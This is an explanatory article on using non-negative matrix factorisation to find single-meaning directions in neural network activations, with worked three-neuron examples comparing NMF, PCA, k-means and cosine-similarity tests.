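# Non-negative matrix factorisation as a way to find single-meaning directions in neural network activations

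## Neurons, directions and the search for single meanings

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is a method for writing a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, apply it to recordings of a network's internal values. They hope that each part it produces will match one thing the network has learned to detect, such as a dog's nose or a comma in a list. They use NMF instead of the simpler approach of examining one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

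### Layers, samples and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The simplest common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron's value is never negative. The GPT-2 language models instead use the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. Its curve is smooth and stays close to ReLU's for large positive or negative totals, but it dips below zero for small negative totals, to a minimum of about −0.17. These negative values are a problem for non-negative matrix factorisation, which accepts only non-negative numbers.

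Let d be the number of neurons in a chosen layer. Each input produces d values there, one per neuron, and this list of values is an activation sample. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of a word) gives one sample. In an image network, the same neurons operate at every position of a grid laid over the picture, so each position gives one sample. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. The input to its layer inception5a is a 7-by-7 grid with 832 values at each position, so one photograph gives 49 samples. Stacking n samples as rows gives an n-by-d matrix A, which NMF factorises.

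A sample is also a point in a space with d axes, one for each neuron, called neuron axes. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, ignoring its length. In a layer of two neurons, the neuron axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (1, 1) is a direction halfway between them. The samples (3, 3) and (0.5, 0.5) both lie along this direction, but (3, 3) is much further from the origin. A sample's response along a direction is the dot product of the sample and the direction scaled to length 1. If all the weight is on one neuron, the response equals that neuron's value.

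### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it responds to one meaning, or to closely related ones, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated meanings. Black and colleagues give one example of a polysemantic neuron from each of two networks. Neuron 233 in layer inception5a of InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and they say it may also respond to boats. In the language model GPT2-Medium, the commas that separate items in a list activate one neuron strongly, but so do certain prepositions and belittling adjectives such as "small" and "lame".

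Researchers usually find such neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and noticing that they fall into separate groups. This method is quick but relies heavily on the researcher's judgement, and it can miss a meaning that produces only moderate activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They count a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its value also influences the network's behaviour on both concepts, which the top-activating inputs alone cannot show.

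Single neurons are a reasonable place to look for single meanings because ReLU and GELU act on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the neuron axes a "privileged basis" for this reason. Such a basis favours, to some extent, features (the properties that a network represents) that line up with neurons. The residual stream of a language model, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no activation function of its own and so no privileged basis. One could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with different "neurons". Even where a privileged basis exists, features often don't line up with neurons, and the paper reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models.

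### Superposition, and the turn to directions

Their explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can use these directions to represent more features, but the features then interfere with one another. When one feature is present, features with overlapping directions appear to be slightly present too.

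*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a two-dimensional layer represents three features. Their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is present, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. The arrangement therefore works as long as features seldom occur together.

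Elhage and colleagues observed small networks learning arrangements of this kind. They gave a model five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Five features in two dimensions cannot each have their own neuron, so polysemantic neurons are unavoidable.

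Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on two neuron axes, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features remain at right angles and no information is lost. Having more neurons than features does not guarantee monosemantic neurons either. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input. Changing only the learning rate produced networks that ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, all with the same error. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

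Under either explanation, the remedy is to look for directions. If the features have merely been rotated away from the neuron axes, the right directions will separate them completely. Under superposition, however, even a correct direction picks up some interference from its neighbours. Black and colleagues conclude that some feature directions must then be polysemantic themselves, at least if one ignores the activation functions that filter out weak interference.

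Behind the search stands what they call the features-as-directions view: the angle of a sample carries its meaning, and its length carries the intensity, or the strength with which the network represents that meaning. When several features are present at once, the sample is roughly their sum,

sample ≈ c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + c_kD_k,

where each D is a direction and each c, its coefficient, is the amount of that direction in the sample. Written for all n samples together, this is A ≈ CD, the form that NMF imposes on the data. The classic support for the view comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". There are counterexamples as well, among them features spread over several interacting dimensions, and Barez and colleagues treat the view as a useful approximation that holds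 in some settings. Black and colleagues doubt that length is only ever a matter of intensity.

The view does not specify which directions to examine. Every weighted combination of neurons is a direction, and most directions combine several meanings. Elhage and colleagues are confident that "cat" and "car" are features and that "cat + car" is a mixture, but they admit that they have no satisfactory general definition of a feature.

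The best-known way to learn directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation sample from a few directions in a large set, usually several times larger than d. Its encoder computes a coefficient for every direction, commonly ending in a ReLU so that none is negative. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt sample plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. With a ReLU, the coefficients are non-negative, as in NMF, but the directions may have negative entries, which NMF forbids. SAEs have produced many directions that are more monosemantic than single neurons. However, Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the directions stay the same when an SAE is retrained from a different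 random start.

### Labels, single meanings and use

The phrase "the dog-nose direction" can mean that a direction is easy to label, that it responds only to dog noses, or that the network uses it to process dog noses. Real directions seldom meet all three conditions. Barez and colleagues describe an imaginary neuron that meets all three for the word "blue". Its value is large wherever the word occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and changing the value pushes the output towards or away from blue-related ideas.

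A direction's label can seem accurate even when it misses a second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a direction that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. Somebody labels it "Socrates" and checks the label on randomly chosen text. Hardly any of that text mentions either, so the label correctly predicts no response almost every time and looks perfect. Zhang and Wang propose a harder test, in which a language model is given only the label and must rank three passages by how strongly each activates the direction. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of directions with the largest share of the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest (guessing would give about 17%). The gap is small, but the lower score is for the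 directions that matter most to anyone explaining a sample.

Published work sometimes treats a labelling score as a measure of single meaning. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on a new kind of SAE, measures monosemanticity by how accurately a language model judges whether a further passage that activates a direction fits with the passages that activate it most. This score gives some information about consistency, but it cannot detect a meaning that never appears in the passages. A direction might also respond to exactly one thing that people have no word for, so it could be hard to label despite having a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before chemists understand it.

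Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a direction even if people can describe it well. They cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several of the usual evaluations. To show that the network uses a direction, one has to intervene by altering a sample along it and observing how the output changes. Zhang and Wang did this with two SAE directions from a small language model, one that responded to "the" and one that responded to possessives such as "whose". They added each direction in turn at places where neither was naturally active, and both raised the model's score for the same next word, by 0.556 and 0.611 on average. Since directions with different triggers had nearly the same effect, a list of what activates a direction is a poor guide to what it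 does. Comparing NMF directions with recorded samples involves no intervention, so it can provide evidence about labels and single meanings but not about whether the network uses the directions.

### Measuring single meaning

There is no agreed measure of monosemanticity. In an artificial setting one can at least write down a sensible candidate, as Jermyn and colleagues did for their small networks. They presented each feature alone, at strength 1, and recorded the neuron's value. With a(j) for the neuron's value on feature j, their measure is

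r = max a(j) / Σ max(0, a(j)),

the strongest response divided by the sum of all the positive ones. (They add a tiny constant below the line, so that a neuron that never responds does not cause a division by zero.) A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. One with responses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to m features scores 1/m. They called a neuron monosemantic when r exceeded 0.999, and said openly that the exact threshold was arbitrary.

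The measure needs a complete list of features, which was available because the data were synthetic. Nobody has such a list for a photograph classifier or a language model. The measure also treats all features as equally unrelated, so a neuron that responded equally to two breeds of terrier, each listed as a separate feature, would score 0.5, although most people would say it had one meaning.

Real networks require substitute measures of single meaning, and these can disagree. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compared two scores on SAEs they had trained on image models. An existing score measures whether the images that activate an SAE feature are similar according to a separate image model. Their new score measures whether those images also activate the same other features of the SAE. One feature responded to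 islands and musical instruments, and a second responded to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food. The new score was lower for the second feature, at 0.05 against 0.12. The existing score was about 0.3 for both, but higher for the second. It also depended on which separate image model was used.

Researchers have no list of true features and no score that everyone accepts, so in practice they generate candidate directions and then test them. Here, NMF produces the candidates by splitting the matrix A into coefficients and directions. Researchers then compare each candidate with activation samples whose content people have already labelled, using cosine similarity to measure the angle between them. A candidate passes if the closest samples all show dog noses, for example, but fails if they also include metal poles, because it then mixes meanings as neuron 233 does.

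## How the factorisation produces candidate directions

A researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, stacks them as the rows of a matrix A, and chooses k, the number of directions to find. A program then searches for two matrices, C and D, that have no negative entries and whose product CD is as close as possible to A. The k rows of D are the candidate directions. The method uses no labels, so the candidates depend only on the recorded activations, on k and on how the search runs.

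### Building the matrix

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied this procedure to image networks. They knew of no earlier work that used NMF on the activations of a trained network. They combine the activations from all the pictures into one matrix A, with one row for each grid position in each picture. For twenty pictures and a layer with a 14-by-14 grid and 512 neurons, A would have 3,920 rows and 512 columns. The pictures may differ in size, since that changes only the number of rows.

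Flattening discards the arrangement of the positions, so shuffling the rows of A would not change the best-fitting directions. A direction therefore cannot represent "above" or "next to" unless the neurons already respond to such relations. An ear in the top left of one picture and an ear in the bottom right of another count as similar if the same neurons respond to both. The researcher records where each row came from so that the results can be mapped back onto the pictures.

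Other researchers build A differently. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that collect images of a single class, such as rabbits, and factorise each class separately. Some keep one row per position, but CRAFT first averages over the grid, so its directions carry no information about location.

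Ecco is a software library for examining language models. Its documentation page *NMF* includes code that builds A from tokens. The code can join the neurons of several layers into one long row; DistilGPT2, a small language model, has more than 18,000 neurons in all. The code also replaces GELU's negative values with zero so that ordinary NMF can be used, which loses whatever information those values carried. Semi-NMF, a variant, accepts negative values.

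### The factorisation problem

The usual objective is the total squared error:

minimise ‖A − CD‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (CD)ᵢⱼ)², with every entry of C and D zero or positive.

C has n rows (one per sample) and k columns, and D has k rows (one per direction) and d columns. Since k is usually much smaller than n and d, C and D together have far fewer entries than A. For the matrix of 3,920 rows above, setting k = 10 replaces about 2 million numbers with about 44,000. Lee and Seung argue in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that a few vectors can rebuild many samples well only if they capture structure in the data. That structure may not match anything a person would call a meaning.

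Squaring the errors gives large activations a lot of influence. If one sample is ten times as large as another, the same proportional error adds a hundred times as much to the total error. Gillis (2014) points out in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that using squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise (random errors with a bell-shaped distribution), which is not always reasonable for non-negative data, especially when most entries are zero. Lee and Seung also consider a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares A and CD through the logarithm of their ratio.

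To illustrate the objective, suppose a layer of three neurons represents two features with the directions p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2), so the middle neuron is active for both. The five samples are p, 2p, q, 3q and p + q.

| Sample | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2p | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
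| 3q | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| p + q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three neuron columns form A, the last two columns form C, and the rows of D are p and q. The product CD equals A exactly. The coefficients distinguish 2p, which has (2, 0), from p + q, which has (1, 1), even though the middle neuron has the value 2 for both.

With k = 2, every other exact answer differs from this one only in scale and order. The five samples span a plane, and two rows of D can rebuild them exactly only if the rows span the same plane. Every point of that plane has the form αp + βq = (2α, α + β, 2β), whose entries are all non-negative only when α and β are both non-negative. The non-negative part of the plane is therefore the cone between p and q. Since the rows of D are non-negative, both must lie in this cone.

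The sample p contains no q. Using a row of D that contains some q would add q to the reconstruction, and no other row could cancel it, because no row contains a negative amount of q. One row of D must therefore be a multiple of p. By the same argument, the other row must be a multiple of q.

Doubling a row of D and halving the matching column of C leaves their product unchanged, as does reordering the rows of D and the columns of C in the same way. Neither change matters, because a direction has no length and the set of directions is the same in any order.

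This recovery depends on p and q lying at the edges of the non-negative region and on each appearing alone in some sample. Gillis calls a matrix separable when k of its samples generate a cone that contains all the others, as p and q do here. His example is hyperspectral imaging, where each pixel records the light reflected at 100 to 200 wavelengths and separability requires every material to fill at least one pixel by itself. Algorithms can find the pure samples of a separable matrix efficiently, even with some noise. In a real network's activations, however, nobody knows in advance whether each feature ever appears alone, and without such samples NMF may return directions that mix features.

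### Why non-negative factors tend to be parts

An exact reconstruction of the sample p = (2, 1, 0) cannot use the direction (1, 1, 1). Any positive coefficient would add to neuron 3, which is zero in the sample, and no other direction could cancel this because contributions can only add. In general, a direction can contribute to an exact reconstruction only if all the neurons in it are active in the sample. If many samples share a direction, its neurons must be active in all of them. This pushes D towards small groups of neurons that recur together across samples, which are the "parts" meant here. In an approximate factorisation, a direction may overshoot, but the overshoot adds to the error.

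Gillis illustrates this with a collection of 2,429 photographs of faces, factorised with k = 49. Each row of D is a small image, and the rows show eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. He also gives a more formal reason for the many zeros. At any point where the search can properly stop, each entry of C and D either is zero or has a slope of zero, meaning that a slight change in it would not alter the error to first order. Many entries end up at zero because the error would fall further only if they became negative. By contrast, *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes the factors from the singular value decomposition, an unconstrained alternative, as almost completely dense.

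When the factorisation is applied to activations, a part is a group of neurons rather than a region of a picture. Collins and colleagues often found directions that matched heads or legs, because the positions showing a leg, for example, shared a pattern of neuron values. In another network or layer, the recurring group might correspond to a texture, or to nothing we have a name for.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering are two older ways of summarising a matrix. Fel and colleagues write both, like NMF, as minimising ‖A − CD‖², but with different constraints. PCA requires the rows of D to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, but allows entries of any sign. K-means requires each row of C to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each sample is approximated by one row of D, the centroid of its cluster. The best solutions for the five samples with k =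 2 are as follows.

| Method | Rows of D | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 0 |
| PCA | (0.28, 0.54, 0.79) and (0.87, 0.21, −0.45) | 0 |
| k-means | (0, 3, 6) and (2, 1.5, 1) | 13 |

The PCA result follows Collins and colleagues in not subtracting each neuron's average first, though many versions do. PCA rebuilds the samples perfectly, but neither of its directions is p or q. It could not have returned both, because PCA directions must have a dot product of 0 with each other, and the dot product of p and q is 1. Its first direction is a mixture of the two that is closer to q. To rebuild p, PCA adds 1.11 of this first direction and 1.94 of the second. These contribute +0.88 and −0.88 to neuron 3, which cancel to give the required zero. According to Collins and colleagues, this cancellation is why individual PCA directions are hard to interpret, since a direction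 can contain a large amount of something that is absent from the sample.

K-means fails on this example in a different way. The sample 3q is far from the others, so it gets its own cluster. The centroid of the remaining four is (2, 1.5, 1), which equals p plus half of q. K-means cannot represent p + q as a combination, and it treats q and 3q as different because it compares positions, which depend on length as well as direction. Its advantage is that every reconstruction is an average of real samples, whereas PCA can produce combinations that the network never would, including negative values after a ReLU.

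NMF falls between the two methods because it allows several directions per sample but no subtraction. Fel and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in the same scheme, with a limit on how many coefficients can be nonzero.

### Finding the factors by repeated multiplication

For larger matrices nobody can work out the answer by hand. The general problem is NP-hard, as Gillis notes, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and programs improve a starting guess step by step. Lee and Seung's method is the best known. With the samples as rows, their two updates are

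C ← C ⊙ (ADᵀ) / (CDDᵀ)

D ← D ⊙ (CᵀA) / (CᵀCD)

where ⊙ and the division work entry by entry, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The program fills C and D with positive numbers and alternates the updates until the error has almost stopped falling.

The update multiplies each coefficient by a ratio. The numerator is the dot product of the sample with the coefficient's direction, and the denominator is the dot product of the current reconstruction with that direction. If the sample overlaps the direction more than the reconstruction does, the ratio exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows. If the sample overlaps it less, the coefficient shrinks.

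For the sample p = (2, 1, 0), with the directions temporarily fixed at (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) and both coefficients starting at 1, the reconstruction is (3, 2, 3) and the squared error is 11. The sample's dot products with the two directions are 5 and 3, while the reconstruction's are both 11. The update multiplies each coefficient by the ratio of the sample's dot product to the reconstruction's, giving 5/11 and 3/11, or about 0.45 and 0.27. The error falls to about 1.7. Another update gives about 0.56 and 0.21, raising the coefficient of the direction more similar to p and lowering the other. The updates for D then change the directions, using all the samples at once.

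The entries stay non-negative because each step multiplies and divides only non-negative numbers. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, shows how the rule arises from gradient descent, the standard method of moving each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. For D, with the objective halved to remove a factor of 2, gradient descent gives

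D ← D − η ⊙ (CᵀCD) + η ⊙ (CᵀA),

where η is the step size. Only the middle term could make an entry negative. Lee and Seung give each entry its own step size, η = D / (CᵀCD). The middle term then equals D exactly and cancels the first, which leaves the multiplicative update.

These steps are not small, and large steps in gradient descent can overshoot and increase the error. Lee and Seung proved that their updates never increase it. With C held fixed, they construct a simpler, bowl-shaped function of D that equals the error at the current D and is nowhere below it. The update moves D to the lowest point of the bowl. The error there is at most the height of the bowl, which is at most the error before the update. The same argument works for C with D held fixed.

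An entry that starts at zero can never change, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Cho therefore recommends starting with all entries positive. Gillis notes that an entry can still shrink to zero early and remain there even when increasing it would lower the error. This contradicts Lee and Seung's claim that repeated updates are guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Gillis describes a simple repair, which is to reset entries stuck at zero to a small positive number.

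The multiplicative updates are also slow. When Gillis compared four algorithms on the face photographs and a large set of documents, hierarchical alternating least squares, which updates one direction at a time, found the best solutions in the time allowed. The multiplicative rule remains popular because it is simple and runs well on graphics processors. Collins and colleagues reported factorising the activations of more than 6,000 images at once with k = 5, in under a millisecond per image.

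### Starting values and competing answers

With D fixed, the error is a convex function of C, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. The error is also convex in D with C fixed, but not in C and D together. For example, if A is the single number 1, then C = 2 with D = ½ is exact, and so is C = ½ with D = 2. Halfway between these solutions, C and D both equal 1.25 and their product is about 1.56, so the error rises between two exact solutions. In larger problems, some valleys are deeper than others, and a search that only goes downhill may stop in a shallow one.

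The starting values therefore matter. They are usually random positive numbers. If all entries started equal, every direction would receive the same updates and the directions would remain identical.

*Learning Without Loss* (Elser, 2019) gives an extreme example of how the result can depend on the starting point. The 6-by-6 matrix with entries ((i − j)/5)² has an exact factorisation with k = 5, but a standard solver found it in only 1.6% of attempts from random starts. Researchers use this matrix as a benchmark because it is hard to factorise, and studies of activations seek only an approximate factorisation, so the 1.6% figure is a poor guide to how often those studies fail.

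Another of Elser's tests is closer to the search for features. He made 2,000 pictures by placing the letters w, x, y and z at random in four positions, in two fonts. Ignoring the font, there are 16 combinations of letter and position to find. When a run with k = 16 did less well, it usually missed one combination and found another twice, once in each font. A poor local optimum can therefore look almost entirely correct, and someone who does not know the true list of features would have no way of noticing that one is missing.

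Even an exact factorisation may not be unique. Gillis gives an example with four samples, written here as rows: (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). With k = 3, one exact factorisation uses the first three samples as its directions and rebuilds the fourth by adding half of each. Another uses the three neuron axes. The first suggests three features, each spread over two neurons, whereas the second suggests that each neuron has its own meaning. Both have zero error, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

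Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, observed a similar ambiguity on Swimmer, a standard test set of 256 simple pictures. Each picture shows a figure with a backbone and four limbs, with each limb in one of four positions. Seventeen directions, one for the backbone and one for each limb position, rebuild the pictures exactly. Because the backbone is in every picture, NMF can also divide it among the limbs. With 16 or 17 directions, the runs recovered the 16 limb positions, but the amount of backbone attached to each depended on the random start.

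Researchers commonly run the factorisation from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. This helps avoid poor local minima but cannot decide between factorisations with equal error. Some researchers instead start from k-means centroids or actual samples. Others add a penalty that favours sparse factors, which changes the objective and can rule out some of the alternative factorisations. Ecco's code fixes the random seed, so repeated runs give the same directions, but this doesn't make those directions more likely to be right. Comparing directions across several seeds is more informative, because a direction that appears only once may be a product of its starting point.

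### What changing k does

The best achievable error never increases with k, so error alone cannot determine k. In the three-neuron example, k = 1 means one direction must represent everything, and the best choice is (0.28, 0.54, 0.79), the same mixture of p and q as PCA's first direction. With k = 2, NMF recovers p and q. With k = 3, the answer is no longer unique. One exact solution is the three neuron axes, so the polysemantic middle neuron is again one of the directions.

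For any layer, if the number of directions k equals the number of neurons, setting C = A and making D the neuron axes gives zero error without revealing anything. Choosing a smaller k forces neurons to combine, but a single factorisation then returns fewer directions than there are neurons, whereas superposition would require more. Factorising a narrow set of inputs partly avoids this problem, because fewer features are likely to be present in it. Fel and colleagues note that pooling the directions from separate factorisations of each class typically gives more directions than there are neurons.

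Collins and colleagues showed the effect of k on a set of photographs of a gymnast. With k = 1, the direction covered most of her body. With k = 2, her midsection separated from her limbs, and with k = 3, her arms separated from her legs. With k = 4, a direction appeared for the balance beam. They warn that with k = 1, the direction might pick out the background instead of the main object. A higher k can divide things more finely than is useful. On motorbike pictures with k = 3, two of the three directions were for wheels, one for the top half and one for the bottom.

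The best choice of k depends on how fine a distinction the researcher wants, since "body" and "leg" are both reasonable meanings. Gillis lists the usual ways to choose: trying several values and keeping the most useful, checking how quickly the singular values of A (the strengths of its successive PCA-like components) decrease, and asking someone who knows the data. Khalafyan and colleagues propose a more systematic rule for sets of images, which is to increase k until, for every pixel of every picture, at least one direction gives that pixel a larger share of the total brightness than the picture does, and at least one gives it a smaller share. They found that the directions were stable under weak noise and changes of seed when k was near the resulting value. They tested the rule on pictures, not on network activations.

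### From coefficients to a provisional label

A row of D is a list of d neuron weights, which people can rarely interpret directly. The matching column of C is more helpful because it gives the amount of the direction in each sample. The researcher sorts the samples by this coefficient and names what the inputs with the largest values have in common. In the three-neuron example, the sample 2p has the largest coefficient for direction p, at 2, followed by p and p + q at 1 each. If the inputs behind these samples all showed dog noses, the provisional label would be "dog nose".

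When the rows of A are positions in pictures, Collins and colleagues rearrange each column of C into its original grids and enlarge these to the size of the pictures, which gives heat maps showing where that column's direction is strong. For photographs of cows and of horses, they labelled three directions per animal after looking at the heat maps of only five of about 140 pictures. Where other people had already outlined the parts of an object, they could also assign labels automatically. They marked the strongest quarter of a direction's heat-map values, and gave the direction a part's name if the marked area covered more than half of that part. A direction could get several names this way. With k = 2, for example, one of the gymnast's directions was labelled "arm/leg/head". Fel and colleagues display the image crops with the largest coefficients, and Ecco plots each direction's coefficients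 along the text.

NMF does not fix the scale of each direction, so coefficients of 3 for one direction and 1 for another do not show which is stronger unless the researcher first rescales the rows of D to a common length. A coefficient may also be large because the sample has large values overall, even if the direction accounts for only a small share of them. Looking only at the samples with the largest coefficients can miss a second meaning that produces moderate coefficients, as it can with single neurons.

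A coefficient also depends on the other directions in D. The sample q has a coefficient of 0 for the direction p because the direction q reconstructs it exactly. But p and q share the middle neuron, and their dot product is 1. So a sample and a direction can be related even when their coefficient in C is zero. Cosine similarity compares the two without using the rest of D.

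## Judging a direction by its cosine similarity to activation samples

To test a candidate direction, a researcher computes its cosine similarity with every labelled activation sample and sorts the samples by the result. The direction passes if the samples with the highest values share one meaning. For a direction D_j (row j of D) and a sample a, the cosine similarity is

cos(D_j, a) = (D_j · a) / (‖D_j‖ ‖a‖),

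where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. NMF directions and ReLU samples contain no negative numbers, so their cosines always lie between 0 and 1.

### The test on three neurons

In the three-neuron example, p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2) have a dot product of 1 and each have length √5, so their cosine is 1/5. For p and the mixture p + q = (2, 2, 2), the dot product is 6 and the lengths are √5 and √12, so the cosine is about 0.77. The table lists the cosines for both NMF directions and three others. Samples that differ only in length share a column because they have the same cosine with any given direction.

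| Direction | p and 2p | q and 3q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (NMF) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| q (NMF) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Axis of neuron 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Axis of neuron 2 (the middle one) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| First PCA direction | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Direction p passes because its cosine similarity is highest with the pure p samples, lower with the mixture, which contains some p, and lowest with the pure q samples, which contain none. The pure q samples still score 0.2 because p and q share the middle neuron. The middle neuron's own axis fails because it scores 0.45 with both kinds of pure sample, so the score doesn't distinguish them, and it scores highest with the mixture.

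The axis of neuron 1 also passes, because neuron 1 in this layer is active only when p is present. It scores 0 with q, lower than the 0.2 that direction p scores. Passing is therefore evidence that a direction is associated with one meaning, but several directions can pass for the same meaning, and the test does not identify which one the network uses.

The first PCA direction, (0.28, 0.54, 0.79), is harder to judge. Its two best samples, q and 3q, are both pure q, so anyone who looked only at those would label it "q". But the mixture scores almost as high, and pure p scores 0.49, more than twice its score with the real direction q. The researcher's judgement therefore depends on how far down the list they read.

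### Cosine, coefficient and projection

The coefficients in C measure something different from the cosine. For a sample αp + βq, the coefficient of p is α, whatever the value of β. The cosine with p is

(5α + β) / √(5(5α² + 2αβ + 5β²)).

Suppose a sample is αp + βq, where p and q are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.2. The coefficient α measures how much p the sample contains, while the sample's cosine similarity to p measures how far p dominates it. If α is fixed at 1, the cosine falls from 1 (β = 0) to 0.77 (β = 1) and 0.48 (β = 3), and approaches 0.2 as β grows. A pure q sample has a cosine of 0.2 even though its coefficient of p is 0. Doubling a sample from p to 2p doubles the coefficient but leaves the cosine at 1.

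Real samples usually contain many features at once, which lowers all the cosines. If a sample is the sum of m equally strong features at right angles to each other, its cosine with each of them is 1/√m, or 0.5 for four features and 0.2 for twenty-five. Even a correct direction may therefore never have a cosine near 1 with any recorded sample. Because no fixed threshold would make sense, the test uses the ranking of the samples by cosine.

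A researcher could also sort the samples by their projection, the dot product with the direction scaled to length 1, but long samples can then outrank relevant ones. The projection of 2p onto p is 10/√5, or about 4.47, and the sample 10q, which contains no p, has the same projection.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, set out the general reason. For a direction f and a sample x at an angle θ to it,

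f · x = ‖f‖ ‖x‖ cos θ.

This test compares a direction's average score on text that expresses a concept with its average score on neutral text. If the scores are dot products, the direction's length ‖f‖ cancels when one average is divided by the other, but each sample still counts in proportion to its own length ‖x‖, which raises the average of whichever set has longer samples. Dividing each dot product by both lengths leaves only cos θ. In the three-neuron layer, pure p scores five times as high as pure q on direction p by either method. If the neutral sample is 3q instead, the ratio of projections drops to 1.67, while the ratio of cosines is still 5.

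Cosine similarity ignores a sample's length, so a sample of 0.001p scores a perfect 1 with direction p even though the layer has barely responded. It is undefined for a sample of all zeros, whose length is zero. Length may also carry meaning that cosine similarity misses. Black and colleagues found that lengthening a sample can change how the network classifies the image.

### Spline codes and clusters

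Black and colleagues applied the cosine test to NMF directions in 2022 while arguing for polytopes, rather than directions, as the unit of description. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and a flat boundary in the space of its inputs separates the two cases. Together, the neurons' boundaries cut this space into many convex regions, called polytopes. Within each polytope the same neurons are on, so the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant (an affine transformation).

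Crossing the boundary between neighbouring polytopes switches one neuron on or off, so the network should transform samples in those polytopes similarly, provided no weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore reasoned that a small enough group of neighbouring polytopes should have a single meaning. They predicted that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several such groups, one for each of its meanings.

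They identified each polytope by a spline code, a string with a 1 for every neuron above its threshold and a 0 for every neuron below. With thresholds at zero, the samples p and 2p of the three-neuron layer both have the code 110, q and 3q have 011, and the mixture has 111. The Hamming distance, which is the number of places in which two codes differ, is 2 between p and q and 1 between either of them and the mixture. Polytopes whose codes differ in few places should apply similar transformations.

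A code may cover the neurons of one layer or of several. Although it does not record the size of the activations, Black and colleagues point out that much of this information survives, because each digit places the sample on one side of a boundary, and thousands of such constraints confine it to a small region. GELU does not switch on sharply, so the regions of a GPT-2 model have blurred edges. Zero is still a natural threshold, because GELU's output is negative exactly when its input is negative.

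They then used HDBSCAN to look for groups of similar samples. This clustering program finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters and leaves isolated samples unassigned. They ran it on activations from InceptionV1 and the GPT-2 models, and also on spline codes, using the Hamming distance. They think the choice of program matters little, since any method that groups close neighbours should give similar results. They named each cluster by reading the text or looking at the images behind its samples.

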